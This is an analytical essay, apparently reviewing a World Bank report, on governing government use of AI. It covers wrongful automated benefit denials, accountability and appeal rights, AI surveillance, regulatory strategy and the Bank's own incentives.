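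The Netherlands has a free press, independent courts and a strong parliament, yet it still took years to stop its mistakes. The World Bank warns that mistakes may take even longer to come to light where institutions are weaker. In Chapter 9, on regulation, it describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her right to subsidized grain because an AI system had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of such exclusions.

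The government that rejected the widow had introduced the system to replace the discretion of officials, who can be biased or demand bribes. That is a reasonable aim, and software that applies one rule to everyone is in some ways easier to check than a hundred officials using their own judgment. But the software helps only if outsiders can check it, and the World Bank notes that private suppliers may not have to reveal their code or data.

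### Who answers for a wrong decision

When an official makes a mistake, a court can examine what the official did, what they intended and what harm they caused. Using AI spreads responsibility for the same decision across several organizations. Suppose software wrongly rejects a family's claim for food aid. The developer trained the model on records that the agency supplied. The company that sold the software described its output as advice. The agency trusted the company's accuracy figures, and the official at the counter had 40 other claims to process that day. Each has a partial excuse, so the family has nobody to complain to.

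The simplest solution is to make the agency fully responsible to the family, whatever caused the mistake. The agency can then try to recover its costs from the supplier. Full responsibility also gives the agency a good reason to test the software before buying it and to insist on a contract that lets it see how the software works.

People can't contest an automated decision if they don't know about it. Of the 121 economies in a World Bank database of digital regulation, 43 require that people be told when they are subject to one. Agencies also need to keep the data and the version of the model behind each decision. Otherwise, an update may replace the model before an appeal is heard, and nobody will be able to reconstruct how the decision was made.

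Some governments have written a right of review into their rules. American guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use AI that affects people's rights or safety. In Mexico, digital platform workers can ask for a human to review an algorithm's decision. But an appeal that takes a year is nearly useless to a family that has lost its food aid. Agencies could continue payments until they have heard the appeal. This would cost some money, but it would have spared many Dutch families hardship.

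### When a more capable state is a danger

Surveillance used to be expensive because the police needed people to follow suspects and listen to calls. With AI, the police can identify faces in a crowd in real time and search millions of messages for a few words. At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to an index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The number is probably higher now.

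Research that the World Bank cites found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial recognition and similar technology after political unrest, and that the technology then suppresses further unrest. It is less certain whether people also stop protesting or speaking freely merely because they expect to be watched, and the Bank calls for more research on this in developing countries.

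A surveillance system may also begin as something useful. During the pandemic, Israel used phone tracking that it had developed against terrorism to find people who might have been exposed to the virus, which led to court challenges. Conversely, phone records collected to distribute aid could be used for surveillance, because records that show who is poor can also show who was near a demonstration. A government that collects them for an emergency should keep them from the police and delete them afterwards.

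Laws against such misuse are less common in poorer countries. The World Bank reports that 73 percent of developing countries have a data protection law, compared with 98 percent of advanced economies, and that enforcement is rare. A government could therefore build a system for good reasons and leave it to a successor that faces few legal limits on using it.

AI can also weaken accountability by helping officials dismiss real recordings of their misconduct as fake, since anyone can now produce a convincing fake. Checking a recording takes skilled people, and in 2025 Africa had one active fact-checking organization for every 23 million people, compared with one for every 5 million in Europe.

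### Voluntary standards, existing laws and new rules

The World Bank has good reasons for putting voluntary standards first, existing laws second and new rules last. Technical experts can update a standard, such as a procedure for testing a system, much faster than a parliament can change a law. Organizations have already published or begun work on more than 800 standards related to AI. New laws are also largely untested. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 but has postponed most of its obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027. Copying such a law would not make a poor country safer if it lacked the staff to enforce it.

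The main weakness of voluntary standards is that they rely on companies to act against their own interests, as the Bank acknowledges. Buyers can pressure companies by switching suppliers, but the people who receive benefits or live under police cameras aren't the buyers. Developing countries also have little influence over what the standards contain.

Existing laws have had some success in restricting harmful uses of AI. Senegal's data protection authority stopped a company from using facial recognition to monitor its staff in 2023, and Kenya's data protection authority suspended Worldcoin, a business that scanned people's eyes. In January 2026, the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, and lifted the ban five days later after Grok's maker added safeguards. All three cases were against private companies. A regulator needs more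 independence to stop its own government, although Colombia's Constitutional Court did set limits on judges' use of AI.

Many regulators also lack money. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Large companies can resist regulators. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the country.

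The Bank's advice is not entirely consistent. In the overview, it tells governments to start with voluntary standards, but in Chapter 9 it tells them to start by assessing their existing laws. In that chapter, it also calls for safeguards before AI spreads widely, and for governments to make important standards binding where rights or public safety are at stake. The advice in Chapter 9 is better than the overview's three-step summary, at least for the state's own use of AI.

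In the Dutch case, existing laws against discrimination didn't protect the families in time, and the tax administration could have ignored a voluntary standard. A binding duty to give reasons and to suspend repayments during an appeal would have helped more. Such a duty can apply to every refusal of benefits, whether a person or a computer made it, so a country doesn't have to define AI or hire engineers to adopt it. A government should have rules of this kind in force before it lets software influence who gets food, money or freedom, though voluntary standards may be enough for an assistant that drafts letters.

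### How people have received the recommendation

Early news coverage differed mainly in emphasis. RTHK and Asharq Al-Awsat led with the warning that countries that fail to embrace AI could be left behind. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, an article for the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, stressed that AI may widen the gap between countries unless basics such as electricity and strong institutions are in place. Roy's account is closer to what the World Bank wrote about governance.

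Nayyar argued for speed in a video interview for the launch. In the transcript, included in the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report*, he applies the scarcity argument to government, saying there are "too few skilled public sector officials to better deliver services". This is a serious argument because weak administration also harms people, though less visibly than a scandal does. A family that never gets aid because no official listed it is as badly off as one that an algorithm rejects.

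Some caution is warranted because the World Bank lends money to governments, advises them on what to buy and studies whether the purchases work. Bank researchers helped to design Kenya's mediation algorithm, and the overview credits it with better results than the research has shown. According to Chapter 9, development banks should help spread norms for governing AI through their loans and policy advice. A government that needs a loan may find it hard to reject the advice, even when the evidence is weak.

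On the other hand, few organizations could have surveyed so many governments or gathered so many contracts, and the Bank has published results that do little to promote AI. It describes the poor results in Bangladesh at length and advises against prioritizing language models for frontline health workers. Much of what it tells governments to pay for first, such as power lines and schools, is not AI. Its financial interest is also less direct than a software company's, because it can lend for a road or a hospital instead.

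The Bank could answer much of the concern by having outside researchers evaluate the AI projects it finances and agreeing in advance to publish their findings. To assess governance, the researchers would need to measure more than speed and savings. They could track how many people contested a decision, how long they waited for an answer, and how often the agency changed its decision.
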